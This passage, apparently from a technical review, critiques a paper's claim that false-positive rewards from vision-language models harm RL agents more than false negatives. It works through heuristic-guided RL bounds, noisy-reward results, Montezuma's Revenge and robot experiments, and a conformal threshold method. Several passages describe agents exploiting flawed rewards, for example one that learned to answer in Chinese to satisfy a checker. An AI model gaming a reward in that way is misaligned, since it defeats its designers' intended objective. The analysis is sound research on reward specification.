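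These figures hold only if the agent meets the model's mistakes at random, but an agent learns to return to whatever earns a reward. Suppose the model wrongly rewards just one ledge, and the agent learns to spend 2,000 of its 10,000 steps there. That mistake produces 2,000 false positives, and if the agent has 10 real successes elsewhere, precision is about 0.5%. Conversely, mistakes do no harm if they all lie in rooms that the agent never reaches.

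A low count of false negatives can hide a serious fault in the reward model. If the model never recognises a particular success, the agent gets no reward for returning to that state and may reach it only a few times during training. The count then stays low even though the model is wrong every time.

Error counts alone can't show which kind of error does more harm. In the first row of the table, a false negative would have to do about 1,000 times as much damage as a false positive for the totals to be equal. False positives could still cause most of the harm even if each false negative were 100 times worse. Setting both error rates equal in an experiment doesn't solve this, because 1% of failures and 1% of successes are very different numbers of mistakes. A fair comparison of the harm per error has to control how many times the agent encounters each kind.

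## Whether the proof of the asymmetry holds

Huang and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that false positives do more harm than false negatives. They treat the similarity reward as an estimate of how much reward the agent can still earn, and argue that overestimates do damage that underestimates don't. The argument relies on a framework for making long tasks easier to learn, which Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan developed for other purposes in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

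### Shortening a task with a guess

A heuristic *h*(*s*) is a guess at *V*\*(*s*), the discounted future reward that the best policy would collect from state *s*. With a perfect guess, an agent would only need to look one step ahead. It could add each action's immediate reward to the discounted value of the next state and take the action with the highest total.

Cheng and colleagues let an imperfect guess do part of the planning. They pick a mixing coefficient λ between 0 and 1 and train the agent on an altered reward and a smaller discount factor:

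$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)+(1-\lambda)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[h(s')],\qquad \tilde\gamma=\lambda\gamma$$

where *s*′ is the next state. The agent receives part of the next state's guessed value straight away, and in exchange later rewards count for less. At λ = 1 this is the original task, and at λ = 0 the agent considers only its next step. A discount factor of 0.99 means looking roughly 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 steps ahead. With λ = 0.95, the discount factor drops to about 0.94 and the agent looks only about 17 steps ahead.

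Take a chain of three states, *s*₀, *s*₁ and *s*₂, followed by the goal. In each state the agent can move forward or wait. Reaching the goal pays 1 and ends the task, and nothing else pays. With a discount factor of 0.9, the optimal values are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Now set *h* to exactly these values and λ to 0.5, so that the agent receives 0.45 of the next state's guessed value and the new discount factor is also 0.45. Going straight to the goal from *s*₀ is then worth

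$$0.45\times0.9+0.45\,(0.45\times1)+0.45^2\times1=0.81$$

which matches the true value. Waiting one step first would be worth only 0.73, so the agent moves.

Unlike potential-based shaping, this method doesn't subtract the guess for the state the agent leaves, and it lowers the discount factor. This shortens the task but removes the guarantee that the best policy stays the same, so a bad guess can change that policy while λ is below 1. Cheng and colleagues therefore designed the method to raise λ towards 1 during training, which gradually removes the guess.

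### Regret and bias

The performance gap is *V*\*(*s*₀) − *V*^π(*s*₀), the value of the best policy from the start minus the value of the agent's policy π. Cheng and colleagues proved that it splits exactly into two parts:

$$\text{Regret}=\lambda\big(\tilde V^*(s_0)-\tilde V^\pi(s_0)\big)+\frac{1-\lambda}{1-\gamma}\big(\tilde V^*(d^\pi)-\tilde V^\pi(d^\pi)\big)$$

$$\text{Bias}=V^*(s_0)-\tilde V^*(s_0)+\frac{\gamma(1-\lambda)}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[h(s')-\tilde V^*(s')\big]$$

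A tilde marks a value in the altered task, *d*^π stands for an average over the states the agent visits, and the expectation in the bias is over the states it moves to. Regret measures how much the agent still has to learn about the altered task. It can't be negative, because no policy beats the best one. Bias is the part of the gap that comes from training on the altered task instead of the real one.

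They then derived an upper limit on the bias:

$$\text{Bias}\le(1-\lambda)\gamma\,(U+O)$$

$$U=\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\Big[\sum_{t\ge1}(\lambda\gamma)^{t-1}\big(V^*(s_t)-h(s_t)\big)\Big],\qquad O=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t\ge1}\gamma^{t-1}\big(h(s_t)-\tilde V^*(s_t)\big)\Big]$$

The underestimation term, *U*, adds up how far the guess falls short along the best policy's route. The overestimation term, *O*, adds up how far the guess exceeds the best value in the altered task, along the agent's own route.

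*O* is the harder one to control because the agent's route changes as it learns. But it can't be positive if the heuristic satisfies this condition in every state:

$$\max_a\big(r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[h(s')]\big)\ge h(s)$$

The right-hand side is the guess for the current state. The left-hand side is the most the agent can expect if it takes one step and then relies on the guess for the next state. Cheng and colleagues call a heuristic that meets this condition improvable, and prove that such a heuristic never exceeds the best value in the altered task. The upper limit then depends only on *U*.

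### From a false reward to a broken condition

Huang and colleagues assume that each instruction has landmark states that show it has been fulfilled, such as the foot of the ladder for "climb down the ladder". They need this assumption because a heuristic depends only on the current state, while a similarity reward can depend on a stretch of past behaviour. They acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof that their results extend to reward models that depend on past behaviour.

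The next step in the proof links false rewards to values that are too high. With a single reward of 1 at the goal, a state *k* steps away is worth γ^*k*. Suppose the score suggests that the agent has finished an instruction and has 40 steps left. At γ = 0.99, the estimated value is about 0.67. If the agent hasn't finished the instruction, it still has to do it properly, which might leave 80 steps and a true value of about 0.45, so the false reward makes the estimate too high by about 0.22.

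They then show that one such overestimate breaks the condition above, even if the guesses for all the next states are no higher than their true values. In that case, the agent can expect at most *V*\*(*s*) by looking one step ahead, which is lower than *h*(*s*), so the condition fails at *s*.

The theorem combines these steps. False negatives keep the heuristic pessimistic, so *O* stays at or below zero and the upper limit on the bias still holds. False positives break the pessimism condition, so *O* can become positive and the bias can grow. The theorem in the fourth version of the paper describes this as "potentially leading to slower convergence". The fifth version makes the stronger claim that the bias increases without an upper bound.

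The third step is correct, and a more general statement also holds. An improvable heuristic never exceeds *V*\*, so a heuristic that overestimates *V*\* anywhere must violate the improvability condition somewhere. The problems are in the other steps.

Whether a false positive is an overestimate depends on the size of the reward. Huang and colleagues count any reward above zero as a false positive if the agent hasn't fulfilled the instruction. Suppose an agent stands by the ladder, 50 steps from the goal, and receives 0.25. The true value of that state at γ = 0.99 is about 0.61. As an estimate of future reward, 0.25 is too low, so this false positive is an underestimate.

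The formula in the fourth version's appendix causes a bigger problem. At a landmark, it sets

$$h(s_t)=A(s_t)\,V^*(s_t)$$

and everywhere else it sets *h* to zero. *A* compares the scores the agent has earned so far with those of an ideal run, and Huang and colleagues state that it lies between 0 and 1. If so, *h* can never exceed *V*\*, and even the worst reward model can't produce the overestimates that the theorem is about. They could allow *A* to exceed 1 when a bad run scores higher than the ideal one, but then the formula would need a different justification.

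With the same formula, the condition fails even when the reward model is perfect. At the foot of the ladder, which is a landmark, *h* equals *V*\*. If the next state is ordinary floor, its *h* is zero, so stepping forward has an estimated value of zero. Waiting at the landmark gives γ*h*(*s*), which is also less than *h*(*s*). The condition therefore fails at any landmark where no single step leads to the goal or to another state with a high enough *h*.

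### A single missed reward can break the condition

Huang and colleagues call a heuristic pessimistic if it meets the one-step condition, which they say essentially means it never overestimates the true value. The condition is stricter than that, because a heuristic can stay at or below *V*\* everywhere and still fail it.

The three-state chain shows this when the guesses at *s*₀ and *s*₂ stay correct but the guess at *s*₁ is zero, as if the reward model had missed that stage.

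| State | True value *V*\* | Guess *h* | Best one-step estimate | Is the condition met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *s*₀ | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.73 | No |
| *s*₁ | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | Yes |
| *s*₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |

At *s*₀, moving forward leads to a state with a guess of zero. Waiting gives 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.73, which is still below the guess of 0.81, so one false negative breaks the condition even though there are no false positives.

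It can also stop the agent from learning to reach the goal. With λ = 0.5, moving from *s*₀ now earns nothing at first and is worth 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.405 in the altered task. Waiting earns 0.45 × 0.81 = 0.3645 at every step, so waiting forever is worth 0.3645/(1 − 0.45), or about 0.66. The best policy in the altered task is therefore to wait forever.

For an agent that waits, the guess at *s*₀ exceeds the best altered value by about 0.147 at every step, so *O* is 0.147/(1 − 0.9), or about 1.47. The theorem requires this term to be zero or negative when the only errors are false negatives. The agent loses the full 0.81 it could have earned, all of it from bias, because the agent has already learned the best policy for the altered task.

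The damage occurs only when λ is below about 0.72 and the agent can repeatedly collect the correct reward at *s*₀. If the model had missed every stage, *h* would be zero everywhere, the condition would hold, and the agent would move forward.

Overestimates can also prevent the agent from reaching the goal. If the guesses at *s*₁ and *s*₂ are correct, raising the guess at *s*₀ from 0.81 to anything above 0.99 makes waiting the best policy. That takes an error of only about 0.18, while an underestimate at *s*₁ needs an error of about 0.33. This chain is therefore more sensitive to a false positive at *s*₀ than to a false negative at *s*₁.

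Cheng and colleagues had already given an example of a heuristic that misleads without overestimating any value. In their ten-state chain, a small reward lies just to the left of the starting state. Going right is better in the long run but brings a penalty early on. Their bad heuristic is the true value of a short-sighted policy. A policy's true value can't exceed *V*\*, so this heuristic never overestimates, and it even keeps *O* at or below zero. With λ = 0.5, it still failed to produce the best policy. The value of a random policy worked much better as a heuristic, even though it was lower at the starting state, because it rose and fell along the chain in the same way as *V*\*.

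Bellman-consistent pessimism, described by Cheng and colleagues, does guarantee the one-step condition. It requires each guess to be low compared with the guesses for the states that follow, not just compared with *V*\*. A reward model that misses one stage but recognises the stages around it doesn't meet this requirement.

The terms "admissible" and "pessimistic" are easy to mix up. Huang and colleagues say their analysis is grounded in heuristic admissibility, a concept from automated planning. Cheng and colleagues warn that admissibility and pessimism are opposites. When the aim is to maximise reward, an admissible heuristic never underestimates the optimal value, while a pessimistic one never overestimates it.

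### Raising every guess changes nothing

Another result in Cheng and colleagues' paper makes the asymmetry hard to defend. Adding the same number to the guess for every state changes neither the regret nor the bias, so both depend only on how the guesses compare with one another.

Suppose the heuristic is 0.1 above the correct value at every state in the chain, including the state after the goal, which the framework treats as lasting for ever. At λ = 0.5, the overestimation term *O* rises to about 0.18, and the underestimation term *U* falls to about −0.18. They cancel, and the agent still learns the best policy. Huang and colleagues note that raising the heuristic pushes the two terms in opposite directions, but their proof treats a positive *O* as the problem without accounting for the fall in *U*.

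The same rule means a false negative can have the same effect as a set of false positives. A guess that is 0.9 too low at *s*₁ and correct elsewhere produces the same regret and bias as one that is correct at *s*₁ and 0.9 too high elsewhere. A theorem about whether guesses lie above or below *V*\* can't separate the two cases.

This equivalence depends on the task never ending. If the episode stops at the goal, an agent can collect more of a constant extra reward per step by delaying the finish.

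### A loose upper limit is not slow learning

The fifth version's claim of unlimited bias is wrong for rewards of this kind. If *h* lies between 0 and 1, the guess can exceed the best altered value by at most 1 at any step. Adding this up gives

$$O\le1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

which is 100 at γ = 0.99 and 20 at γ = 0.95. That's large, but it is a limit.

The bias itself has a much lower limit. It equals the performance gap minus the regret, and regret is never negative, so the bias can't exceed the gap. If rewards are never negative, the gap can't exceed *V*\*(*s*₀). For a goal 100 steps away at γ = 0.99, the bias is therefore at most about 0.37, however many false positives there are, so an upper limit of 50 or 100 gives no information about it.

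The appendix doesn't prove unlimited bias either. In the fourth version, Huang and colleagues observe that overestimates have no closed-form limit and that a feedback loop is possible, in which the agent visits overestimated states, learns to favour them, and visits more of them. This is a plausible account of reward hacking, but the possibility of a loop doesn't show that one occurs, and the bias could be limited even if its limit has no closed form.

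Even a correct comparison of upper limits on harm wouldn't establish which error is worse, because the error with the higher limit could still do less harm. To prove that false positives do more harm, the theorem would need a lower limit on their harm that is higher than the upper limit for false negatives.

The limit also does not support a claim about speed, because it applies to bias, which measures how much value the agent loses by training on an altered task. Regret reflects how quickly the agent learns that task, but Huang and colleagues deliberately set it aside as a matter for the learning algorithm.

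### The agents trained with the full discount factor

The theorem applies to an agent that receives the heuristic reward and trains with the smaller discount factor λγ. The pseudocode in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (where λ appears as β) multiplies the similarity reward by (1 − λ)γ, as the framework requires, but trains the agent with the full γ. The paper lists discount factors of 0.99 for *Montezuma's Revenge* and 0.95 for the other two games, and no separate reduced value.

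The discount factor determines whether the agent reaches the goal in the chain with perfect guesses and λ = 0.5. An agent that waits at *s*₂ receives 0.45 per step. With the shortened discount factor of 0.45, waiting forever is worth 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82, so the agent prefers the goal's reward of 1. With the full discount factor of 0.9, waiting is worth 0.45/0.1 = 4.5, so the agent stops one step short of the goal and stays there, even though every guess is correct.

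The training loop also uses the raw cosine as the reward, not the theorem's heuristic, because computing that heuristic would require knowing *V*\* in advance. It also caps the reward per instruction, which limits this kind of waiting but doesn't appear in the theorem. The theorem is therefore about a different training procedure from the one Huang and colleagues used, though the harm they observed in their agents may well be real.

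### An earlier proof that treats both errors alike

The fourth version's appendix also keeps an older proof, marked as deprecated after a reviewer called it problematic. It divides the agent's runs into acceptable and unacceptable ones and derives a learning rate that depends on

$$\mathbb{E}[G\mid\text{acceptable}]-\mathbb{E}[G\mid\text{unacceptable}]$$

where *G* is a run's total reward. Huang and colleagues point out that false positives raise the second average, which shrinks the difference and slows learning. But false negatives lower the first average and shrink the difference just as much. If a good run should earn 1 and a bad run 0, adding 0.3 to the bad run or removing 0.3 from the good one leaves a difference of 0.7 either way.

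### Errors that strike at random

The same symmetry appears in a simpler and better-established model of reward errors. Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, considered rewards that flip at random, with probabilities that depend on the true reward but not on the state. Let *p* be the chance that a failure earns a reward and *q* the chance that a success doesn't. If the true reward *r* is 0 or 1, the agent receives on average

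$$p+(1-p-q)\,r$$

This follows because a failure earns *p* on average and a success earns 1 − *q*. With *p* = 0.1 and *q* = 0.3, failures average 0.1 and successes average 0.7.

If every episode has the same length, the constant *p* adds the same amount to every policy's total. The factor 1 − *p* − *q* shrinks the differences between policies but preserves their ranking as long as *p* + *q* is less than 1, so neither kind of error changes which policy is best. When *p* + *q* equals 1, the reward carries no information about success, and above 1 the ranking reverses.

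Wang and colleagues also showed how to correct the rewards so that they are right on average when the error rates are known. In this example, the program would replace each observed 1 with 1.5 and each observed 0 with about −0.17. The average reward is then 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.17 ≈ 1 for a true success and 0 for a true failure. With this correction, Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action, still converges to the best policy.

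The cost is extra noise. Their upper limit on the amount of experience needed grows in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{(1-p-q)^2}$$

If the rates add up to 0.4, the limit is about 2.8 times as high as with perfect rewards, and at 0.9 it is 100 times as high. The formula depends only on the sum of the two rates, but it is also an upper limit, so it can't prove that the two errors are equally harmful. Noise also matters in practice. When Wang and colleagues used estimated corrections with PPO on five Atari games, average scores improved by 84.6% at an error rate of 10% and by 80.8% at 30%.

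Even at equal rates, false positives can do much more harm than false negatives when successes are rare. For example, a good policy might succeed once in each 1,000-step episode and a bad policy never. With a false positive rate of 1%, both collect about ten false rewards per episode, give or take three, and the good policy gets one real reward as well. The difference in average reward would reach twice its standard error only after about 80 episodes of each policy. With no false positives and a false negative rate of 50%, the good policy earns a reward in about half its episodes and the bad one never does, so a single reward is enough to tell them apart. False positives do more harm here because each episode has 1,000 chances to produce one, but they don't change which policy is best.

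Random false positives can change the optimal policy when the agent controls the length of the episode. Suppose the episode ends at the goal and has no time limit. An agent one step away can take the reward of 1, or stay out and collect false positives with an expected value of *p*/(1 − γ), where *p* is the false positive rate. At γ = 0.99, staying out is worth more if *p* is above 1%. False negatives alone don't create this incentive, since they never reward a step that should get no reward.

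*The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) points out that random errors can also change which policy scores best when the true reward has more than two levels. For example, suppose a half-finished task should earn 0.5 and a finished one 1. One policy always half-finishes the task. Another finishes it 60% of the time and otherwise earns nothing, so it is better, averaging 0.6 against 0.5. If the reward model mistakes half of the half-finished tasks for finished ones, the first policy's average rises to 0.75 and it wrongly scores higher. This happens because the random error inflates one level of reward and not the others. Similarity scores also have more than two levels, so they may have the same problem.

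### Errors that depend on where the agent is

The errors of a similarity reward are mostly not random, as the rewards for falling off cliffs and the missed "chop grass" showed. We can allow for this by letting both error rates depend on the state:

$$p(s)+\big(1-p(s)-q(s)\big)\,r(s)$$

Where the agent hasn't succeeded, *r*(*s*) is 0 and its average reward is the false positive rate *p*(*s*), so it can raise its total reward by going where *p*(*s*) is highest. The false negative rate *q*(*s*) matters only where the agent has succeeded, and there it can at most reduce the reward to zero.

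This gives a real asymmetry without the theorem. A systematic false positive creates a new target, while a systematic false negative removes one. Even if the model misses every success, reaching the goal is still the best policy under the environment's own reward. There is no similar safeguard for false positives. As Wang and colleagues note, Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that any agent can be misled if we assume nothing about how its rewards are corrupted.

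So the theory supports a narrower claim than the one in the 2024 paper. The most dangerous errors are false positives that occur in particular states, where the agent can find and return to them. False positives scattered at random mainly slow learning, at least when episodes have a fixed length and rewards are all-or-nothing. False negatives can also do harm. In the three-state chain, the reward for the first stage was correct, but the agent stayed there forever because the model had missed the next stage.

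## What controlled comparisons of the two errors show

To separate the effects of the two errors, Huang and colleagues built artificial reward models that use the game's internal state to detect exactly when the agent reaches a subgoal. These models make only the errors that the researchers add.

### Removing true rewards or adding false ones

In the first test, the researchers started with a faultless version of Pixl2R, which rewards the agent for reaching each subgoal in the instructions. They created false negatives by removing the reward from *x*% of the subgoal states. They created false positives by keeping every subgoal reward and adding a one-off reward of 0.1 at other locations, covering *x*% of the map.

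The agents with false positives had the larger drop in final score. The paper's abstract presents this as confirmation that false positives do more harm, but the discussion of the result says only that false negatives "may be less detrimental".

The comparison is uneven because a map has few subgoals and many irrelevant locations, so the same *x*% produces very different amounts of error. Suppose there are 20 subgoals worth 1 each and 2,000 irrelevant locations, and *x* is 10. One group of agents loses 2 rewards, worth 2 in total. The other gains up to 200 false rewards worth 0.1 each, which is up to 100 times as many errors and ten times as much reward. The totals would match only on a map with ten irrelevant locations per subgoal.

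An agent won't visit every location, so the gap is smaller than this in practice. The false rewards were also fairly mild, since the agent could collect each one only once. Scattered one-off rewards work a little like a novelty bonus, because the agent has to go somewhere new to get the next one.

The test therefore compares the total damage from each kind of error, not the harm done by a single error.

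A missed reward also does more harm if the instruction pointer advances only when the reward model detects a completed subgoal, rather than when the game records one. If the model missed 10% of subgoals at random, such a pointer would get past the first ten only about 35% of the time.

### Three simulated rewards in Montezuma's Revenge

In the second set of experiments, the agent has to leave each of three rooms in *Montezuma's Revenge* through a particular door. Huang and colleagues read the agent's coordinates from the game, marked target positions for each instruction, and then wrote three reward models.

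The perfect model rewards the agent for reaching each target, and only in the right order. The near-miss model also requires the right order but gives a small reward for entering a circle around each target. The third model doesn't check the order, so the agent can earn the reward for a late instruction without completing the earlier ones.

The researchers combined these rewards with PPO and usually added the novelty bonus RND. They measured how often the agent reached the door and the area under its learning curve, which is larger if the agent learns sooner or ends up with more reward. If the curve runs from 0 to 1, for example, an agent that switches from always failing to always succeeding 45% of the way through training has an area of 0.55.

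| Novelty bonus | Simulated reward | Area under the curve | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | All failed | 0% |
| None | Perfect | 0.287 ± 0.048 | 100% |
| None | Near misses or order ignored | Not run | Not run |
| RND | None | 0.550 ± 0.066 | 100% |
| RND | Perfect | 0.608 ± 0.073 | 100% |
| RND | Near misses | 0.183 ± 0.187 | 73.3% |
| RND | Order ignored | 0.051 ± 0.116 | 16.7% |

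Both kinds of false positive did significantly worse than RND alone. The near-miss result had a spread as large as its average, so some runs must have learned fairly well while others learned almost nothing. The benefit of adding a perfect reward to RND is much less certain. The gain of 0.058 is smaller than the spread of either result, though Huang and colleagues call it a remarkable synergy.

The test covers one game and five runs per agent. If each run were scored only as a success or failure, the success rates would be multiples of 20%, so 73.3% and 16.7% must come from a finer count, such as repeated attempts by each trained agent. The smallest number of attempts that gives both figures is 30. But attempts by the same trained agent aren't independent, so the sample size for judging the result's reliability is still five runs per agent.

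### What the movement maps showed

Huang and colleagues also mapped where the agents went and found that those with RND and no language reward took a shortcut. They jumped straight to a rope, while the expert's instructions send the agent down a ladder and along a conveyor belt. PPO with a perfect reward learned more slowly than PPO with RND (0.287 against 0.550) because its rewards led it along this longer route.

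The map for near-miss rewards looked much like the one for perfect rewards, except that the agents spent more time at dead ends, such as the bottom of cliffs. An agent that falls off a ledge near a target can earn the reward by passing through the circle on its way down.

When the reward did not depend on the order of the instructions, the agents kept pursuing the reward for the last one, "walk left to the door". The door needs a key, so they couldn't leave. Completing every instruction would still have earned the most reward, so the errors didn't make staying at the door the best policy. The agents stopped exploring for a better one, and RND didn't get them exploring again within the training budget. Agents get stuck in the dead-end corridor of the earlier example in the same way.

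The last result probably overstates this fault's effect in the usual training loop, where the agent receives one sentence at a time from the pointer. Huang and colleagues reply that a single sentence may contain several steps whose order the pointer can't enforce. That's true of "pick up a tool, then fix a machine", but most of the sample commands from their *Montezuma's Revenge* walkthrough describe one action.

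### How much the result depends on the novelty bonus

None of the three simulated models produces false negatives, so Huang and colleagues represent that error with the agents that use RND and no language reward, reasoning that a model that misses every success gives no reward. Relative to the perfect reward with RND, missing every success lowered the area under the curve by 0.058, and adding near-miss rewards lowered it by 0.425.

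But these agents didn't need language rewards because RND was enough to get them to the door, and by a shorter route. Without RND, the same change had the opposite effect. PPO succeeded 100% of the time with a perfect reward and never succeeded with no language reward. Missed rewards can therefore prevent an agent from succeeding when nothing else encourages it to explore.

The table has no result for false positives without RND, so it can't show which error is worse in that case. Missing everything gives a 0% success rate, so false positives could do no worse. They could easily do better, because the near-miss model still gives every correct reward and an agent that enters a circle is at least close to a real target.

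False negatives can do more harm when an agent misses some rewards than when it misses all of them. In the three-state chain of the previous section, the agent failed to reach the goal because it missed one reward, and missing all of them would not have stopped it. An experiment on false negatives therefore needs agents that receive only some of their rewards, as in the injected-error test.

The *Montezuma's Revenge* results suggest that a designer who already has a good novelty bonus may be better off with no language reward than with a carelessly designed one. If the agent has nothing else to learn from, the results show only that some correct rewards are essential.

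### Equal rates can mean unequal doses

The matching problem also arises outside this experiment, and *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) addresses it explicitly. In that setting, an overseer steps in when the agent goes wrong, which gives the agent a penalty of −1 and ends the episode. A false positive here is therefore an undeserved punishment rather than an undeserved reward. If the overseer misses a proportion *q* of the cases that call for stepping in, the average penalty shrinks from −1 to −(1 − *q*), and nothing else changes. A needless intervention, by contrast, cuts off the rest of the episode.

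*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* therefore converts the false positive rate per step, *p*, into the chance of at least one false positive in an episode:

$$1-(1-p)^T$$

where *T* is the usual length of a successful episode. If *T* is 200, a rate of 1% per step becomes 87% per episode. The trained agents coped very well with false negatives and were somewhat sensitive to false positives, but only at extremely high levels.

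*What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) tested both errors in a system where a VLM gives a robot one command after another and a success detector decides when each command is complete. The experiment corrupted the detector with false positives or false negatives at rates of 10%, 30% and 50%. Neither error did any harm at 10%. At higher rates, false positives damaged performance drastically, while the effect of false negatives stayed moderate.

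Suppose the detector checks three times before the robot finishes a command. At a false positive rate of 30%, the detector ends 66% of commands too early. At the same false negative rate, the robot finishes the command and then waits, on average, less than half a check interval longer.

The researchers point out that this comparison also depends on the errors being independent. A real detector that misses a success is likely to miss it again a moment later, because the view has hardly changed, so the command may continue for a very long time. The detector also doesn't train the robot, so the experiment is better evidence about moving an instruction pointer than about learning from a false reward.

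*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained language models to write code using the results of automatic tests, and flipped each result with the same probability whether it was a pass or a fail. If a program must pass all ten of its tests to earn a reward, flipping 10% of results makes a correct program fail about 65% of the time, while a program that should fail one test passes about 4% of the time. Equal error rates on single tests therefore produce a much higher false negative rate than false positive rate for whole programs.

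### Controlled tests of visual rewards in 2026

No study yet seems to have set both errors by hand in a visual reward and then trained agents on it. Luo and colleagues came closest with their drawer experiment, in which they kept the starting point, algorithm and budget the same and changed only the reward. Their comparison with true completion therefore isolates the effect of systematic false positives.

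In the main comparison, the reward was Robometer's estimate of the probability of success in the final frame. Over eight runs per reward, training on this estimate led to 8.3 ± 3.3 percentage points more wrong-drawer failures than training on true completion. A second reward model, RoboReward-8B, had a similar effect. On a physical robot, the policies trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, compared with 10.0% for those trained on true completion.

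The researchers also removed the error by rescoring each attempt with images in which every object the instruction doesn't name was back in its original position. An opened wrong drawer then looked closed and no longer earned a reward. With this correction, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9, about the same as with true completion. This is strong evidence that the false positives caused the extra failures.

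Success still rose by 10.2 points with the uncorrected Robometer reward, so the false positives added a new kind of failure without stopping the robots from learning the task. One likely reason is that the policy already succeeded 17.2% of the time before this training. An agent in *Montezuma's Revenge* starts with no successes, and false rewards can keep it from ever finding one.

Luo and colleagues also showed that the harm from a false positive depends on what it replaces. Opening the wrong drawer scores much higher than an attempt that achieves nothing, so training turns many such attempts into wrong-drawer openings, even though opening the correct drawer scores at least as high. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube and ignore a decoy. Before training, the researchers predicted which of three arrangements would lead the robot to stack the decoy more often. The rate rose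 from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and didn't rise in the other two.

In two other papers from 2026, agents learned only from a visual reward. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a robot learning to assemble a nut earned more and more reward from a VLM but never completed the task, because the VLM often gave reward before the task was done. Schroeder and colleagues also trained robots from a random policy with no other reward, but with their own reward model, the robots failed mostly because the rewards were flat or noisy. Either problem can therefore leave an agent with no successes. Neither paper compared equal amounts of the two errors, so they can't show which is worse.

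### Evidence from language models

Researchers have studied false positives and false negatives more closely in language models trained with automatic answer checkers. These models can already solve some of their problems when training starts, and they don't have to explore an environment, so the results only partly apply to agents trained with vision-language rewards.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this work, mainly distinguishes between errors that a model can exploit and errors that it can't. In one case, faulty tests let wrong programs pass, which inflated the reward during training. The models' accuracy on new problems didn't change, and the false positives didn't become more common over 800 training steps. False positives that happen in the same place every time therefore cause harm only if the learner can produce more of them.

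In the same review, false negatives slowed early learning and lowered the final result, and learning stalled when they covered a whole subject area. When a checker rejected answers in English, a model learned to answer in Chinese. Systematic false negatives can therefore push a learner away from one correct behaviour and towards another that happens to earn the reward.

The balance between false positives and false negatives may also matter. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models the two error rates separately and cites controlled experiments from 2025 in which an imbalance between them made a model collapse onto a narrow set of answers.

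### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would start with a perfect reward taken from the game's internal state and add four kinds of error:

| | Random | Systematic |
|---|---|---|
| False positive | Any failed attempt may earn the reward by chance | Falling off one particular ledge always earns it |
| False negative | Any success may go unrewarded by chance | Climbing one particular ladder never earns it |

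Each group of agents should receive the same number of errors, with the same total size. The researchers could set these amounts using a half-trained agent, because an untrained one has almost no successes to miss. Suppose the half-trained agent reaches 100 subgoals in 10,000 steps and earns a reward of 1 for each. The false negative groups would lose 20 of those rewards, and the false positive groups would gain 20 false rewards of 1. A further group with 200 false rewards of 0.1 would show whether many small errors do as much harm as a few large ones.

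The amounts of false positives and false negatives should be matched only at the start of the experiment. If agents learn to visit the ledge more often, the number of false positives will grow, and that growth is part of the harm. Correcting for it during training would remove the effect the experiment is meant to measure.

The researchers would then repeat every condition with and without a novelty bonus, which would fill the gap in the *Montezuma's Revenge* table. They would also need to test several learning algorithms, since PPO may forget a rare success that SAC could learn from again. They should also vary whether the agent can collect a false reward repeatedly, whether doing so ends the episode, and whether the pointer follows the game's record or the reward model. They should count true successes and record what the agent did when it failed.

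Huang and colleagues' general claim would hold if false positives did more harm than false negatives in every condition. The theory suggests a more mixed result. Systematic false positives would do the most harm when agents can repeat them, and systematic false negatives would do comparable harm when agents have no novelty bonus. Random false positives and false negatives of equal number and size may do similar amounts of harm.

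The main obstacle is the amount of compute required. If results vary as much as the near-miss runs did, detecting a difference of 0.1 in the area under the curve with 80% probability would take about 55 runs per group. Testing four kinds of error, with and without a bonus, under three algorithms makes 24 groups, or about 1,300 runs for one game and one amount of error. That is a lot of compute for *Montezuma's Revenge*, but small Minigrid mazes like those of Khabibullaev and Dandekar would need much less.

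## Whether fewer and surer rewards improve learning

Huang and colleagues designed BiMI (Binary Mutual Information) around their view that false positives do more harm than false negatives. The agent gets a single reward per instruction, and only when the score passes a threshold, instead of a cosine reward at every step. The reward is smaller for instructions that the reward model detects very often. The researchers accept that the threshold may cause more false negatives, because some real successes will score below it. If they're right that false positives do more harm, agents should still learn better.

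### A threshold taken from known successes

A cosine similarity of 0.3 has no fixed meaning, so Huang and colleagues choose BiMI's cutoff by conformal prediction, a method that turns any score into a yes-or-no answer with a chosen rate of misses. They calibrate it on clips of behaviour paired with instructions that the behaviour is known to fulfil.

Suppose the calibration set has 99 matching pairs. The program sorts their scores, which leaves 100 gaps, counting the open ends below the lowest score and above the highest. If a new matching pair comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to land in any of these gaps. Ten of them lie below the tenth-lowest score, so with the threshold at that score, the new pair has a 90% chance of passing. The method works for any distribution of scores and requires no examples of failure.

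The designer picks the acceptable miss rate, α, and Huang and colleagues chose 0.1. Their text promises that at least 90% of true pairs will pass, but the algorithm they print does something else. Take ten matching pairs that score 0.21, 0.22 and so on up to 0.30. To keep nine of the ten, the threshold has to be 0.22. (A 90% guarantee for a new pair would need 0.21, because two of the eleven gaps lie below 0.22.) The printed algorithm first computes a quantile level,

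$$\frac{\lceil (10-1)\times 0.9\rceil}{10}=0.9$$

and then returns the score at that level, rounding down, which is 0.29. Only two of the ten pairs pass. With a large calibration set, about 10% of true pairs would pass instead of 90%.

Recall on the test recordings was between 0.95 and 0.98, which is consistent with the text but not with the algorithm. The code therefore probably uses the lower threshold, and the printed algorithm may have 1 − α where it should have α. However, two of the recall figures, 0.9842 and 0.9657, appear for both Crafter and *Montezuma's Revenge*, which would be a strange coincidence for recordings of two different games. Recall is also higher than the roughly 90% expected with a large calibration set, so either the test pairs scored higher than the calibration pairs or the threshold was lower than described.

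### A limit on missed successes

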